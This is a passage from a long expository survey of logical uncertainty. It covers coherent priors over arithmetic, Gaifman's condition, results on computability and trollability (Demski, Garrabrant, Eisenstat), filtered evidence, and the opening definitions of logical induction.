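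The addition law holds because, with probability 1, the process keeps "A or B" exactly when it keeps at least one of A and B, and keeps "A and B" exactly when it keeps both. For example, if it has kept "A or B", it cannot keep both ¬A and ¬B, so it eventually keeps at least one of A and B. The law is then the ordinary rule for the probability that at least one of two events happens. For every sentence A, the process eventually keeps either A or ¬A, so the random theory is a completion of T.

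The prior also gives a positive probability to every statement consistent with T, because any such statement might be drawn first. A Rosser sentence R and its negation are both consistent with T, so both have positive probability. P(R) is the chance that the first kept statements to settle R imply it rather than its negation.

No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because it would have to recognise every contradiction. Demski approximates P(A) by generating a sequence of samples. For the t-th sample, the program draws statements until it gets A or ¬A. After each draw it spends t steps looking for a contradiction, and discards the statement it just drew if it finds one. The fraction of samples that end with A approaches P(A), because any contradiction can be found in finitely many steps, and samples with an undetected one become rarer as t grows.

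The program cannot determine how close its estimates are to P. If the shortest disproof of A takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find, A may keep appearing in a good share of the samples until t is about that large, even though P(A) = 0. Until then, the program treats A like any other open question. Demski considers this an advantage, because the approximation can give provable and refutable statements probabilities between 0 and 1, while P gives them only 1 or 0. The unfinished computation, not the prior itself, therefore resembles an agent with logical uncertainty.

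### How close to computable a coherent prior can be

Mercier and colleagues approach the same problem from inductive logic, the attempt to use probabilities to describe how evidence supports hypotheses. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked for an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities we can access. Mercier and colleagues take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, and the second to require, ideally, a computable P.

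They construct coherent priors that fall just short of this. They begin with a limit-computable completion of Peano arithmetic, extended with empirical predicates such as "toss number x comes up heads". A single completion is useless as a prior, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and evidence cannot change them. So they take a weighted mixture of several. If one completion contains "toss 1 comes up heads" and another contains "toss 1 comes up tails", and each has weight 1/2, then learning that the toss came up heads moves all the weight to the first. Such a mixture is limit-computable, and so are its conditional probabilities, because they are ratios of limit-computable numbers.

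These priors are *Delta-2* in the classification of statements by their quantifiers, which means that they can be defined both by a formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y ..." and by one of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...". Mercier and colleagues prove that Delta-2 is the best possible. No program can even produce, for every statement A, lower bounds such as "the probability of A is at least 0.6" that get arbitrarily close to P(A). Since P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), lower bounds for ¬A give upper bounds for A. Running the program on both A and ¬A would therefore narrow P(A) to an interval as small as we like, which would make P computable, and it is not.

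Any finite mixture of completions of T gives probability 0 to some theories that T does not rule out. For example, ten rounds of adding a Rosser sentence or its negation to T produce 1,024 theories, each consistent with T but incompatible with the others. Every completion of T extends exactly one of them, so a mixture of 1,000 completions gives probability 0 to at least 24. Demski's prior gives all 1,024 a positive probability.

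Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings a limit-computable prior, including their own, is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast an estimate improves as the sample grows. With a limit-computable prior, nobody knows how far the current guess is from P(A), or even whether it is too high or too low. A better construction would not help, because if we could calculate how fast the guesses converge, we could compute P, which is impossible. But their verdict is too harsh if we are interested in the guesses themselves, which can be sensible or silly long before they settle.

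### Gaifman's condition

Coherence relates P to what T proves. An agent might also want P to reflect what is true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In 1964 Gaifman proposed a condition for this, which Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later named after him. The probability of a universal statement has to be the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions:

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞.

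Equivalently, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. This seems reasonable, because a universal statement about the natural numbers is true exactly when all its instances are. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition follows if we define probabilities over structures in which every object has a name, as 0, 1, 2 and so on do in arithmetic.

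Demski's prior violates it. Take Con(T), the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, T proves each instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and the limit of these probabilities is 1. But ¬Con(T) is also consistent with T, so Demski's process might draw it first, and P(Con(T)) is therefore less than 1. The consistent theories that include ¬Con(T) don't prove of any specific number that it codes a contradiction. They are true only in non-standard models, where the supposed proof is one of the extra elements.

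The example also shows that a coherent agent cannot learn a universal statement about a checkable property from its instances. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for many even numbers, but a coherent P assigns each of those results probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on them changes nothing. Under Gaifman's condition, if the conjecture is true, P must also assign the whole conjecture probability 1 from the start.

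This certainty extends to all of arithmetic. If P is coherent and satisfies Gaifman's condition, then P(A) = 1 for every true arithmetical statement A and P(A) = 0 for every false one. Mercier and colleagues prove this for Peano arithmetic by working up through the quantifiers:

1. T proves every true Sigma-1 statement, so all of these have probability 1.
2. Suppose "every number has this checkable property" is true. T proves each instance, so the finite conjunctions have probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the universal statement. All true Pi-1 statements therefore have probability 1.
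3. A false Sigma-1 statement is the negation of a true Pi-1 statement, and a false Pi-1 statement is the negation of a true Sigma-1 statement. All of these have probability 0.
4. Every instance of a true Pi-2 statement is a true Sigma-1 statement, with probability 1 by step 1. The finite conjunctions again have probability 1, and so does the Pi-2 statement. If a Pi-2 statement is false, one of its instances is a false Sigma-1 statement, with probability 0 by step 3, which brings the whole statement down to 0.
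5. The same steps deal with statements that have three alternating quantifiers, then four, and so on. Every arithmetical statement is equivalent to one of these.

So P gives every true arithmetical statement probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If an agent's theory proves a false arithmetical statement, no coherent prior for that theory can satisfy Gaifman's condition, because P would have to give that statement both 1 and 0. For example, the theory U, which is consistent but proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, has coherent priors, but none of them satisfies the condition.

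Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose a formula True(x) held for exactly the codes of true statements. The diagonal lemma would then give a statement D equivalent to ¬True(⌜D⌝), so D would be true exactly when it was not true. No formula can define P either, because "P gives the statement with code x more than 1/2" would then define truth.

Such a P is much further from computable than Demski's prior. Demski's prior is limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any accuracy. No program can do this for P with a halting oracle, with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that use a halting oracle, or with any oracle reached by repeating this step finitely many times, because arithmetic can define everything that programs with such oracles compute.

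### Priors that take arithmetic for granted

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accept this consequence. Their language consists of arithmetic and some empirical predicates. Their possible worlds all contain the same natural numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as which tosses of a coin come up heads. Every arithmetical truth holds in all the worlds, so it has probability 1 by definition. They remark that P as a whole therefore cannot be defined in arithmetic.

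They measure the complexity of P using only its values on quantifier-free combinations of simple empirical statements, which determine all its other values. For a coin that comes up heads with probability p, the probability that k particular tosses are heads and m others are tails is pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. A program can calculate this if it can calculate p, so in this sense the prior is computable. The prior nevertheless gives a definite probability to statements such as "heads comes up infinitely often".

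Gaifman and Snir use this framework to study learning from experience. If the evidence gradually settles every simple empirical fact, the probability of any true hypothesis tends to 1 and that of any false one to 0, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability 0. Two agents also come to agree about all hypotheses at once, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent statements, because no evidence can raise a probability from 0. A less dogmatic prior, which gives positive probability to wider classes of hypotheses, has to be more complex to define.

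Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part of such a prior gives no information about arithmetic, even though arithmetic was the reason for having a rich language. The objection is fair if the agent is uncertain about mathematics. If someone is unsure about both a coin and Goldbach's conjecture, the prior helps only with the coin, because Gaifman and Snir treat the conjecture as already settled.

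*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) extends the approach to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over functions and properties. It combines Gaifman's condition with a principle that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, so that the prior can become confident of universal hypotheses as confirming instances accumulate. The strong form of Cournot's principle gives positive probability to every statement that is true in some structure, which conflicts with Gaifman's condition. In arithmetic, for instance, ¬Con(T) is true in some non-standard model of T, but Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0.

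A weaker form of the principle avoids the conflict by applying, roughly, only to statements that can be true in a structure where names in the language are enough to tell different functions apart. Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors satisfy both this weaker principle and Gaifman's condition, and that these priors learn universal hypotheses in the limit. We can construct one by choosing a suitable structure for each such statement and giving each structure a positive weight. But according to Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the result to Will Sawin and Abram Demski, the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

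### Learning every true Pi-1 statement

Perhaps Gaifman's condition is too strong, and an agent should only have to become certain of true Pi-1 statements, which are the kind that a single counterexample would refute. A program could try to do this with guesses that improve over time. Sawin and Demski found a drawback in 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if the probabilities of true Pi-1 statements converge to 1 and some plausible coherence properties hold, then some short true Pi-2 statements must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

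A very weak form of coherence is enough for the argument. Suppose that:

1. A program computes a number pₜ(A) for every statement A and time t, and for each A these numbers approach a limit P(A).
2. P(A) = 1 for every true Pi-1 statement A.
3. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1.

Then for every ε > 0 there is a true Pi-2 statement whose limiting probability is at most ε. To prove it for ε = 1/100, use the diagonal lemma to find a Pi-2 statement φ for which

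T proves: φ ↔ for every s there is a t > s such that pₜ(φ) < 1/100.

So φ is true exactly when the program's probability for φ drops below 1% again and again, without end. Suppose φ is false.

1. Then there is a time s after which the program's probability for φ never drops below 1%. So P(φ) is at least 1/100.
2. The statement "pₜ(φ) ≥ 1/100 for every t > s" is a true Pi-1 statement, so its limiting probability is 1.
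3. T proves that this statement and φ are not both true. By the third assumption, P(φ) = 0, which contradicts step 1.

So φ is true. The program's probability for φ therefore drops below 1% infinitely often, and its limit cannot be more than 1%.

Repeating the argument with "below 1/k, for every k" in place of "below 1/100" produces a true Pi-2 statement whose limiting probability is exactly 0. If T is sound, this statement is consistent with T, so an open-minded agent should give it a positive probability. This leads to the conflict that Garrabrant and colleagues report. No agent whose beliefs a program can approximate can at once be certain in the limit of all true Pi-1 statements, open-minded about everything T leaves open, and coherent in even a very weak sense.

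The three assumptions can hold together. For example, if T is sound, a program can guess 1 for each Pi-1 statement until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, and always guess 0 for every other statement. This is a poor way to reason, since it gives 0 to many statements and also to their negations. If full coherence is required, however, even the first two assumptions cannot both hold. Garrabrant and colleagues note that coherence in the limit, computable approximation and certainty about true Pi-1 statements are incompatible.

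We can see why by repeating the inseparability argument with a halting oracle. Suppose a coherent, limit-computable P assigns probability 1 to every true Pi-1 statement, and let T⁺ be T with all those statements as extra axioms. Then P assigns 1 to whatever T⁺ proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. A program with a halting oracle can compute P to within 1/4, because it can use the oracle to check when the successive guesses for P will no longer change by more than that. The program could therefore separate the statements T⁺ proves from those it refutes.

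But T⁺ can verify every finished run of a program with a halting oracle. If the oracle answered that some program halts, T proves it, and if the oracle answered that a program runs forever, that answer is one of the new axioms. The separating program could therefore predict what any program with a halting oracle outputs, whenever that program produces an output. This is impossible for the same reason as with ordinary programs, because a program could get the prediction about itself and output the opposite.

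An agent therefore has three options. It can drop the requirement of certainty about every true Pi-1 statement, as with Demski's prior and logical inductors, but then it never becomes fully certain of Con(T) from T alone, however long it computes. It can keep that requirement and accept only a weak kind of coherence, but then it gives probability 0 to some true statement, perhaps one of the form "this program halts on every input". Or it can use a prior such as that of Hutter and colleagues, which no program can approximate.

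The first option seems the least damaging. An agent that gives Con(T) a probability of 0.9 can still act on it, and can raise the probability if it accepts a stronger theory. Once an agent gives a true statement probability 0, it can't recover by conditioning on evidence. And if no program can approach the prior, the agent has no approximation to act on.

### Coherence as an ideal

A natural reply to all these results is that coherence describes the beliefs an agent would reach after thinking forever. On this view, it was never a rule for agents with limited time, who can only move towards those beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends this kind of idealisation in epistemology. She argues that any theory adapted to real agents has to decide which of their limitations count as excuses. Limited memory usually counts and wishful thinking does not, but she sees no principled way to decide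 in general.

David Thorstad replies that we can draw the line according to an agent's fixed cognitive architecture. Working memory, for example, has a fixed capacity, while its contents change from moment to moment. Thorstad holds that what is rational for an agent depends on its abilities, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), looks for a middle position. If rationality requires obeying the laws of probability exactly, and no human can, then everyone is irrational, and the theory can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who follows horoscopes. But standards that vary with each agent's memory and speed do not form a general theory. Lopez-Wild therefore assumes only that an agent's reasoning is computable, and ignores limits on time and memory. If no computable agent can satisfy a supposed norm, it is not a norm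 for real agents, and they are not at fault for failing to satisfy it.

By this test, rationality does not require coherence over arithmetical statements, because no program can achieve it. Lopez-Wild uses the test to ask whether probabilities must obey the addition law for infinitely many exclusive events or only for finitely many. He proves that on the spaces he considers, any computable probability that obeys the finite law also obeys the infinite one, and concludes that the infinite law is the right norm. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, also argue that computable probability suits realistic reasoners. They consider agents that learn from streams of observations, where computable priors such as the one for a fair coin are easy to find, so an agent can obey the laws of probability and still be computable. An agent that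 assigns probabilities to the statements of arithmetic cannot do both, and the principle that nobody ought to do the impossible does not determine which weaker laws it should obey instead.

Mercier and colleagues suggest that an agent need not know every theorem, but that once it has learned A and that A implies B, it should be certain of B. In symbols, P(B | A, A → B) = 1. They have not worked out whether this leads to a computable prior that learns logic in a useful way. A program could instead ignore logical relations between statements altogether, but then there would be little point in assigning probabilities to statements of a logical language.

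Requiring coherence only in the limit also has a weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two claims about a long computation with input 7, that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. An agent could give both claims probability 1 until the computation finishes, then correct itself, and do the same with every other computation. It would still be coherent in the limit. A sensible agent would notice much earlier that the two claims exclude each other, and from then on would give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if it couldn't yet work out the answer.

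## Learning from proofs when their order can mislead

An agent that cannot compute coherent probabilities might start with probabilities that respect only the simplest logical relations, then condition on each newly proved theorem as it would on an observation. However, its probabilities would then depend heavily on the order in which it sees the theorems. Someone who chooses the order can make the agent as confident or as doubtful as they like about a statement it has not yet settled, even if they show it only theorems.

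### An agent that knows only truth tables

Suppose T is consistent and the agent's probabilities P have three properties:

- A program can compute P(A) to any accuracy for every statement A.
- P is *propositionally coherent*. It obeys the probability laws for "not", "and", "or" and "if", but treats a statement such as "every x has the property φ" as a single unit and ignores what is inside it.
- P gives every theorem of T a positive probability, so that the agent can condition on it.

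The first two properties are compatible because a finite truth table is enough to check whether one statement follows from others by these four words alone. When the agent learns a theorem B, its probability for A changes from P(A) to P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose the agent gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 80%. It has not computed any far-off digits of pi, and it gives each of them an independent 50% chance of being odd, whether or not the conjecture is true. A speaker who has looked up ten of these digits tells it, "If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then the millionth decimal digit of pi is odd" (or "even", whichever is correct). T proves this implication because it proves the conclusion. The agent then rules out the case where the conjecture is true and the digit has the other parity, which had a probability of 40%. That leaves 40% for the conjecture and 20% against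 it, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Nine more such implications, one for each remaining digit, bring the odds down to 4:1,024 and the probability to under 0.4%.

The digits are unrelated to the conjecture. If the speaker had stated all ten digits, the agent would have stayed at 80%, and it would return to 80% if it learned them afterwards. The implications mislead the agent because the speaker withholds the reason they are true.

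### Why suitable theorems always exist

An agent could guard against this particular trick by calculating digits of pi. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski proves that no such precaution is enough, and credits the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The troll in the title is someone who manipulates a mathematician's beliefs by choosing which theorems to prove.

For any statement A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the speaker needs a theorem B that the agent would find doubtful if it knew A. If every theorem B had P(B | A) > 0.51, then every statement C that T refutes would have P(C | A) < 0.49, since ¬C is a theorem. A program could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by computing probabilities given A to within 0.01 and comparing the results with 1/2. But these two sets are computably inseparable, so some theorem B has P(B | A) ≤ 0.51.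 Demski uses a threshold of exactly 1/2, but closer and closer approximations to a number may never show whether it is above 1/2 or equal to it. The small margin avoids this problem. It also lets the speaker find a suitable B by listing theorems and computing P(B | A) for each until one is clearly below 0.52.

The speaker now shows the agent "A → B", which is a theorem because B is. "A and (A → B)" is equivalent to "A and B", while "¬A and (A → B)" is equivalent to ¬A. So

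new odds of A = P(A and B) / P(¬A) = P(B | A) × old odds of A.

Each such theorem therefore roughly halves the odds of A. The updated probabilities keep the same three properties, so the speaker can repeat the method as often as needed. Even if each theorem multiplies the odds by 0.52, ten theorems lower the agent's probability for A from 80% to under 0.6%. To raise the agent's belief in A, the speaker lowers its belief in ¬A in the same way.

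Mathematicians sometimes respond to implications this way too. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, according to which the axiom of choice lets us divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less sure of the axiom. The agent makes the same kind of inference, but from consequences that someone has selected and that are true regardless of A.

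### Beliefs that never settle

The method also works on statements that T settles, so it matters even to a reader who disregards the agent's beliefs about undecidable statements because no proof will ever correct them. Suppose T refutes A, but the agent has not seen a disproof and gives A a probability of 10%. Fourteen theorems are enough to raise this probability above 99.9%. The agent will correct itself when it sees a disproof, but until then it may act on near-certainty in a statement that T refutes.

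For an undecidable statement, the speaker can keep moving the agent's probability up and down forever. In round n, the speaker pushes it below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. This requires that no theorem send the probability to exactly 0 or 1, which holds if the agent gives positive probability to everything consistent with T. Between rounds, the speaker can work through the ordinary list of theorems, so the agent eventually sees every theorem of T and its probability for the statement still does not converge.

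A Bayesian agent's probabilities are usually guaranteed to converge as evidence grows, except in a set of possible worlds to which the agent initially gave probability 0. This guarantee does not apply here, because any computable, propositionally coherent P gives probability 0 to the set of worlds where all of T's theorems are true. If that set had positive probability, a randomised program could draw a world according to P and have a positive chance of separating the provable statements from the refutable ones, which the earlier result about coin flipping rules out.

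Agents that try to anticipate the speaker fail because of the same fact. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski considers a speaker who goes through T's theorems B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, without looking for doubtful ones, and shows the agent A → B₁, A → B₂, A → B₃. After n steps the odds of A have been multiplied by P(B₁ and … and Bₙ | A). If this factor always stayed above some positive number, the agent would be giving positive probability to all the theorems at once, which that fact rules out. So the factor tends to 0, and so does the agent's probability for A. This happens even if the agent has far more computing power than the speaker and predicts each new theorem with growing confidence, because its confidence can't grow fast enough to keep the factor from tending to 0.

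Extra computing power helps if the agent proves each Bₙ itself before the speaker gets to it, because it then learns nothing from A → Bₙ. But the agent's own theorem prover also finds theorems in some order, and a bad order could mislead the agent even without an adversary. Demski treats the troll mainly as a personification of this danger.

### Learning that a statement is provable

In Demski's original, slightly different proposal, an agent that sees a proof of B conditions on □B, the statement that B has a proof in T. Its beliefs obey the general laws of □ and also □A → A for every A, so learning □B makes it certain of B. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove all these implications, but an agent that trusts T can still believe them. These laws form a logic called GLS, and a program can check what follows from it, so such beliefs can be computable.

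The speaker can still mislead the agent after this change. Let ◊A stand for ¬□¬A, which means that T does not refute A. Suppose the agent considers a disproof of A possible but not certain. The speaker again shows it A → B for some theorem B, and the agent conditions on □(A → B).

1. If T refutes A, then T proves A → B whatever B is. So the new information removes none of the cases where A is refutable, and it multiplies the odds of ◊A by P(□(A → B) | ◊A).
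2. If T proved both A → C and A → ¬C, it would refute A. Given ◊A, the probabilities of □(A → C) and □(A → ¬C) therefore add up to at most 1.
3. If P(□(A → B) | ◊A) were above 0.51 for every theorem B, it would be below 0.49 for every refutable statement in place of B, and a program could again separate the two sets.

So the speaker can always find a theorem that roughly halves the odds of ◊A. (Demski's published proof uses P(◊B | ◊A) instead, and one of its inequalities points the wrong way. The version here avoids that step.) Since □¬A implies ¬A, the agent's probability for A is never higher than its probability for ◊A, and both fall together. The agent becomes convinced that A has a disproof, or that A has a proof if the speaker uses ¬A in place of A.

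### Eisenstat's prior

In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested to Demski that the agent's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If someone shows you balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the colours depends on whether they picked the balls at random. The agent in the earlier example learns "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, this digit is odd" and never considers why it is hearing this.

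*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes the source into account. Like Demski's 2012 prior, it draws statements at random and discards any that contradict those already kept, and P(A) is the probability that the process ever keeps A. But it tests for contradictions only by truth tables, which a program can do. The chance of drawing statement A at any draw is a fixed weight μ(A) > 0, and the weights add up to 1.

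Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of kept statements as the order in which someone announces them or the agent proves them. When the agent hears B as the fifth announcement, it conditions on "the fifth statement in the sequence is B" instead of on B.

Call A *open* if neither A nor ¬A follows by truth tables from the announcements so far. As long as A is open, the process might draw it next. It does so with a probability of at least μ(A), because discarding other statements can only improve A's chances. The same is true of ¬A, and once ¬A has appeared, A cannot. So while A is open,

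μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(¬A),

no matter what the agent has heard. If Goldbach's conjecture and its negation each have weight 0.01, the speaker with the digits of pi can never push the agent below 1% or above 99%. Hearing A → B still counts somewhat against A, because A becomes impossible if the process draws ¬B first. But there is always a chance that A itself comes first, and no supply of implications can reduce this chance below μ(A).

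These bounds protect only a few statements well. At most 100 statements can have a weight of 0.01 or more, since the weights add up to 1. If A and ¬A each have a weight of one in a billion, the bounds allow P(A) to move almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Why its beliefs settle

Even for such a statement, however, the speaker cannot keep P(A) from converging. Demski's post proves this for the case where the announcements never settle A, and the following argument is close to a simplification that a commenter proposed.

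We can choose a finite set Φ of statements that includes A and ¬A and is large enough that the statements outside it have a total weight of less than 1% of μ(A) + μ(¬A). The process then has less than a 1% chance of drawing a statement from outside Φ before it draws A or ¬A, whatever the speaker has announced.

There are only finitely many ways to assign "true" and "false" to the statements in Φ. Announcements can rule out some of these assignments but never restore one, so eventually they rule out no more. From then on, the process follows the same rules for as long as it draws from Φ, whatever else the speaker announces. Later announcements can therefore change P(A) by at most 1%. We can replace 1% with any smaller margin by taking a larger Φ, so P(A) converges.

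The limit depends only on the set of statements that the speaker eventually announces, not on their order, because that set determines which assignments are ruled out. If the set includes every theorem of T, the limit is fully coherent. The agent begins with no knowledge of T's theorems beyond truth tables, and its probabilities converge to a distribution over T's completions. This is compatible with the result that no program computes a coherent P, because the agent only approaches the limit and cannot tell how near it is.

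### What the prior cannot learn

In 2020 Demski called Eisenstat's prior "dumb". It treats announcements as draws with fixed weights, so it includes no hypothesis in which they follow a deeper pattern. Announcements that each even number from 4 to a billion is the sum of two primes hardly raise the probability it assigns to the next even number being one too. Under this prior, if there is a general law, the law itself should eventually be announced.

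The agent is also permanently wrong about a speaker who announces only theorems. For every A, the process is certain to produce either A or ¬A eventually, so the agent always expects to hear an announcement that settles each undecidable statement. No such announcement ever comes, but the agent keeps expecting one.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, tries to change the prior so that an agent using it learns more. In Eisenstat's version, the truth-table test is the only constraint on the sequence. The new version adds randomly drawn constraints, which are programs that read a sequence of statements and accept or reject it within a time limit. It discards any program that rejects what the agent has already heard. One useful constraint would reject every sequence containing both "machine M outputs A" and ¬A. An agent that kept this constraint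 would have learned to trust M, even about statements it could not check.

Two problems remained. First, a constraint can accept a sequence for a long time and then reject both A and ¬A as the next statement, so the process has to drop the constraint. The agent therefore expects some rules that have always held to stop holding one day. Second, the prior is computable because A or ¬A almost certainly appears by a known time, but an agent that predicted the speaker well might expect to hear neither for an astronomically long time.

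### Conditioning on the fact that someone said it

When a selective speaker tells you A, the standard Bayesian advice is to condition on the fact that the speaker said A, and not merely on A. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives the example of someone hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The seller may make only true statements but can leave out inconvenient facts.

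The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A prize is behind one of three doors and you have chosen door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with a goat behind it, and this time opens door 3. If you condition only on the fact that door 3 has a goat behind it, the prize is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. But the host was certain to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, and had an even chance of opening it if the prize was behind door 1, so the probability that the prize is behind door 2 is 2/3.

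Eisenstat's prior follows the advice with a very crude model of the speaker, and one would like to give it a better one. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that this soon becomes impossible. The argument concerns a listener whose beliefs have four properties, both at the start and after every update:

- *Rich hypotheses.* For every computably enumerable set of statements, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
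- *Trust.* If the speaker might claim A at time t, then P(A | the speaker claims A at time t) = 1.
- *Minimal consistency.* P(A) + P(¬A) ≤ 1 for every statement A.
- *Computability.* A program can compute the listener's probabilities to any accuracy.

Demski labels the claim that no listener has all four "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a proof sketch:

1. Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker will list exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic, in one particular order. Suppose H has positive probability and the speaker keeps saying what H predicts.
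2. Every hypothesis that eventually predicts something else eventually fails, so after finitely many announcements P(H) exceeds 0.6.
3. According to H, the speaker will claim each theorem B at some definite time. The listener therefore gives this claim a probability above 0.6, and by trust P(B) > 0.6 too.
4. If Peano arithmetic refutes C, then P(¬C) > 0.6, and by minimal consistency P(C) < 0.4.
5. A program that computed P to within 0.1 could separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

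The first step needs slightly more than the first property provides. A set can be listed in uncountably many orders, and a listener could give positive probability to the set without giving any to any single order. Demski suggests adding the missing assumption. A commenter replied that it follows automatically if the listener's hypotheses are programs, since there are only countably many programs and each one has its own order. The argument is valid with this assumption, provided that minimal consistency holds both before and after updates.

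Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem because it lacks rich hypotheses. It assigns probability 1 to the speaker eventually settling every statement, so it gives H probability 0.

### Which property to give up

The problem remains even if the listener only considers it possible that the speaker is perfectly honest, because no program could then compute the listener's probabilities conditional on the speaker being honest. Rejecting perfect trust is therefore not enough, although it seems the easiest of the four to reject because real speakers make mistakes. One could insist that an agent should not even consider a perfectly reliable source possible. Demski finds this reply unappealing but has no strong argument against it.

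A commenter on the post made the more precise objection that the argument requires the listener to trust everything the speaker will *ever* say. The listener has to believe B today because the speaker will claim it in a trillion years. A weaker rule, that whatever the speaker says in the next thousand steps is true, would block step 3 for theorems that come later, and a program can work out the rule's consequences. Demski replied that an agent using the weaker rule can no longer represent the simple idea that the speaker is always right.

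Another commenter thought that the trouble came from expecting the listener to know in advance everything a program will ever list, and that honesty was irrelevant. Under H, a listener can easily predict the next announcement, because a program can list theorems as slowly as it likes, repeating "1 = 1" while it works on the next one. But finding out whether the speaker will ever claim B is as hard as the halting problem. Yet by the laws of probability, if H implies that the speaker will claim B, a listener who gives H a probability of 0.6 must immediately give at least 0.6 to the speaker claiming B, even if it hasn't worked out the implication.

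We could restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the speaker is a machine with a fixed, finite memory. A program could then work out everything the speaker will eventually say, though this may take far too long to be practical. The agent also couldn't learn that it was listening to a theorem prover. A less drastic option is to use hypotheses that predict only some events. The agent could then learn both to remember the answers it has received and to predict what a particular speaker will say next, without working out everything that the two together imply.

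Giving up minimal consistency is harder to defend. If the listener gave both B and ¬B a probability of 0.6, it would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if B is true and another 60 cents for the opposite bet, spending $1.20 to get back a dollar. One commenter observed that people may half-accept both "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy", but that is because "happy" is vague, unlike statements of arithmetic.

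The remaining issue is computability. Defenders of orthodox Bayesianism can treat the uncomputable theory as an ideal, as they do coherence, and add that real agents should remove inconsistencies whenever they notice them. Demski answers that it matters how they remove them. If an agent's rule of thumb predicts slightly too many primes, the agent should not make up the difference by adding composite numbers to its list of primes. An agent with limited computing power therefore needs rules for correcting itself, which the ideal does not supply.

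The argument's practical importance is less clear. Demski admits to having no convincing everyday example where the standard treatment of selective speakers fails, and agrees in the comments that the result is better understood as a limit on how much Eisenstat's prior could be enriched.

### Whether an agent has to condition on proofs

All these difficulties arise for agents that learn from proofs by conditioning. Demski wanted to retain conditioning because an agent that learned in some other way seemed to have a reason to modify itself. If its future beliefs would differ from its present conditional probabilities, it would expect to make plans it now considers bad.

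*Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) withdraws this argument. To approve of its future plans, an agent only has to trust its future probabilities:

P(A | my future probability for A is p) = p.

If an agent that trusts its future probabilities learned that after another year's work it would give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 95%, it would adopt 95% now, even without knowing how it would react to any particular proof. This trust doesn't force the agent to update by conditioning unless it can predict exactly how it will respond to each proof. It usually can't, because its future calculations may be longer than any it can carry out today. It can therefore endorse a way of learning from proofs that doesn't rely on conditioning, such as logical induction.

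## Logical induction

We can judge an agent's probabilities by how much money others could win by betting against it, without specifying how it should update on each proof. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability in this way. If an agent's probabilities break those laws and it buys and sells bets at them, a bookie can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens. Ruling out every sure loss is too strict for mathematical statements. A bookie who has computed a distant digit of pi can win for certain against an agent who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient agent would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the agent lose some money, but require that no efficient betting strategy win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

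### Prices, theorems and traders

On each day n, the agent announces a price Pₙ(A) between $0 and $1 for every statement A, and a program can compute these prices. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The agent must buy or sell shares at the prices it announces.

Meanwhile, a slow process releases theorems of T. By day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, such as all theorems with a proof of at most n characters. The theorems can come in any order a program can produce, as long as every theorem of T eventually follows by truth tables from those released.

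A trader is a program that issues orders each day, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". The orders can depend on all prices so far, including today's, subject to two restrictions:

- The trader must be efficient. The time it takes to write its orders for day n can grow only polynomially in n, for example like n² or n³.
- Its orders must change continuously with the prices. It can't buy a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, but it can shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises from 49 to 51 cents.

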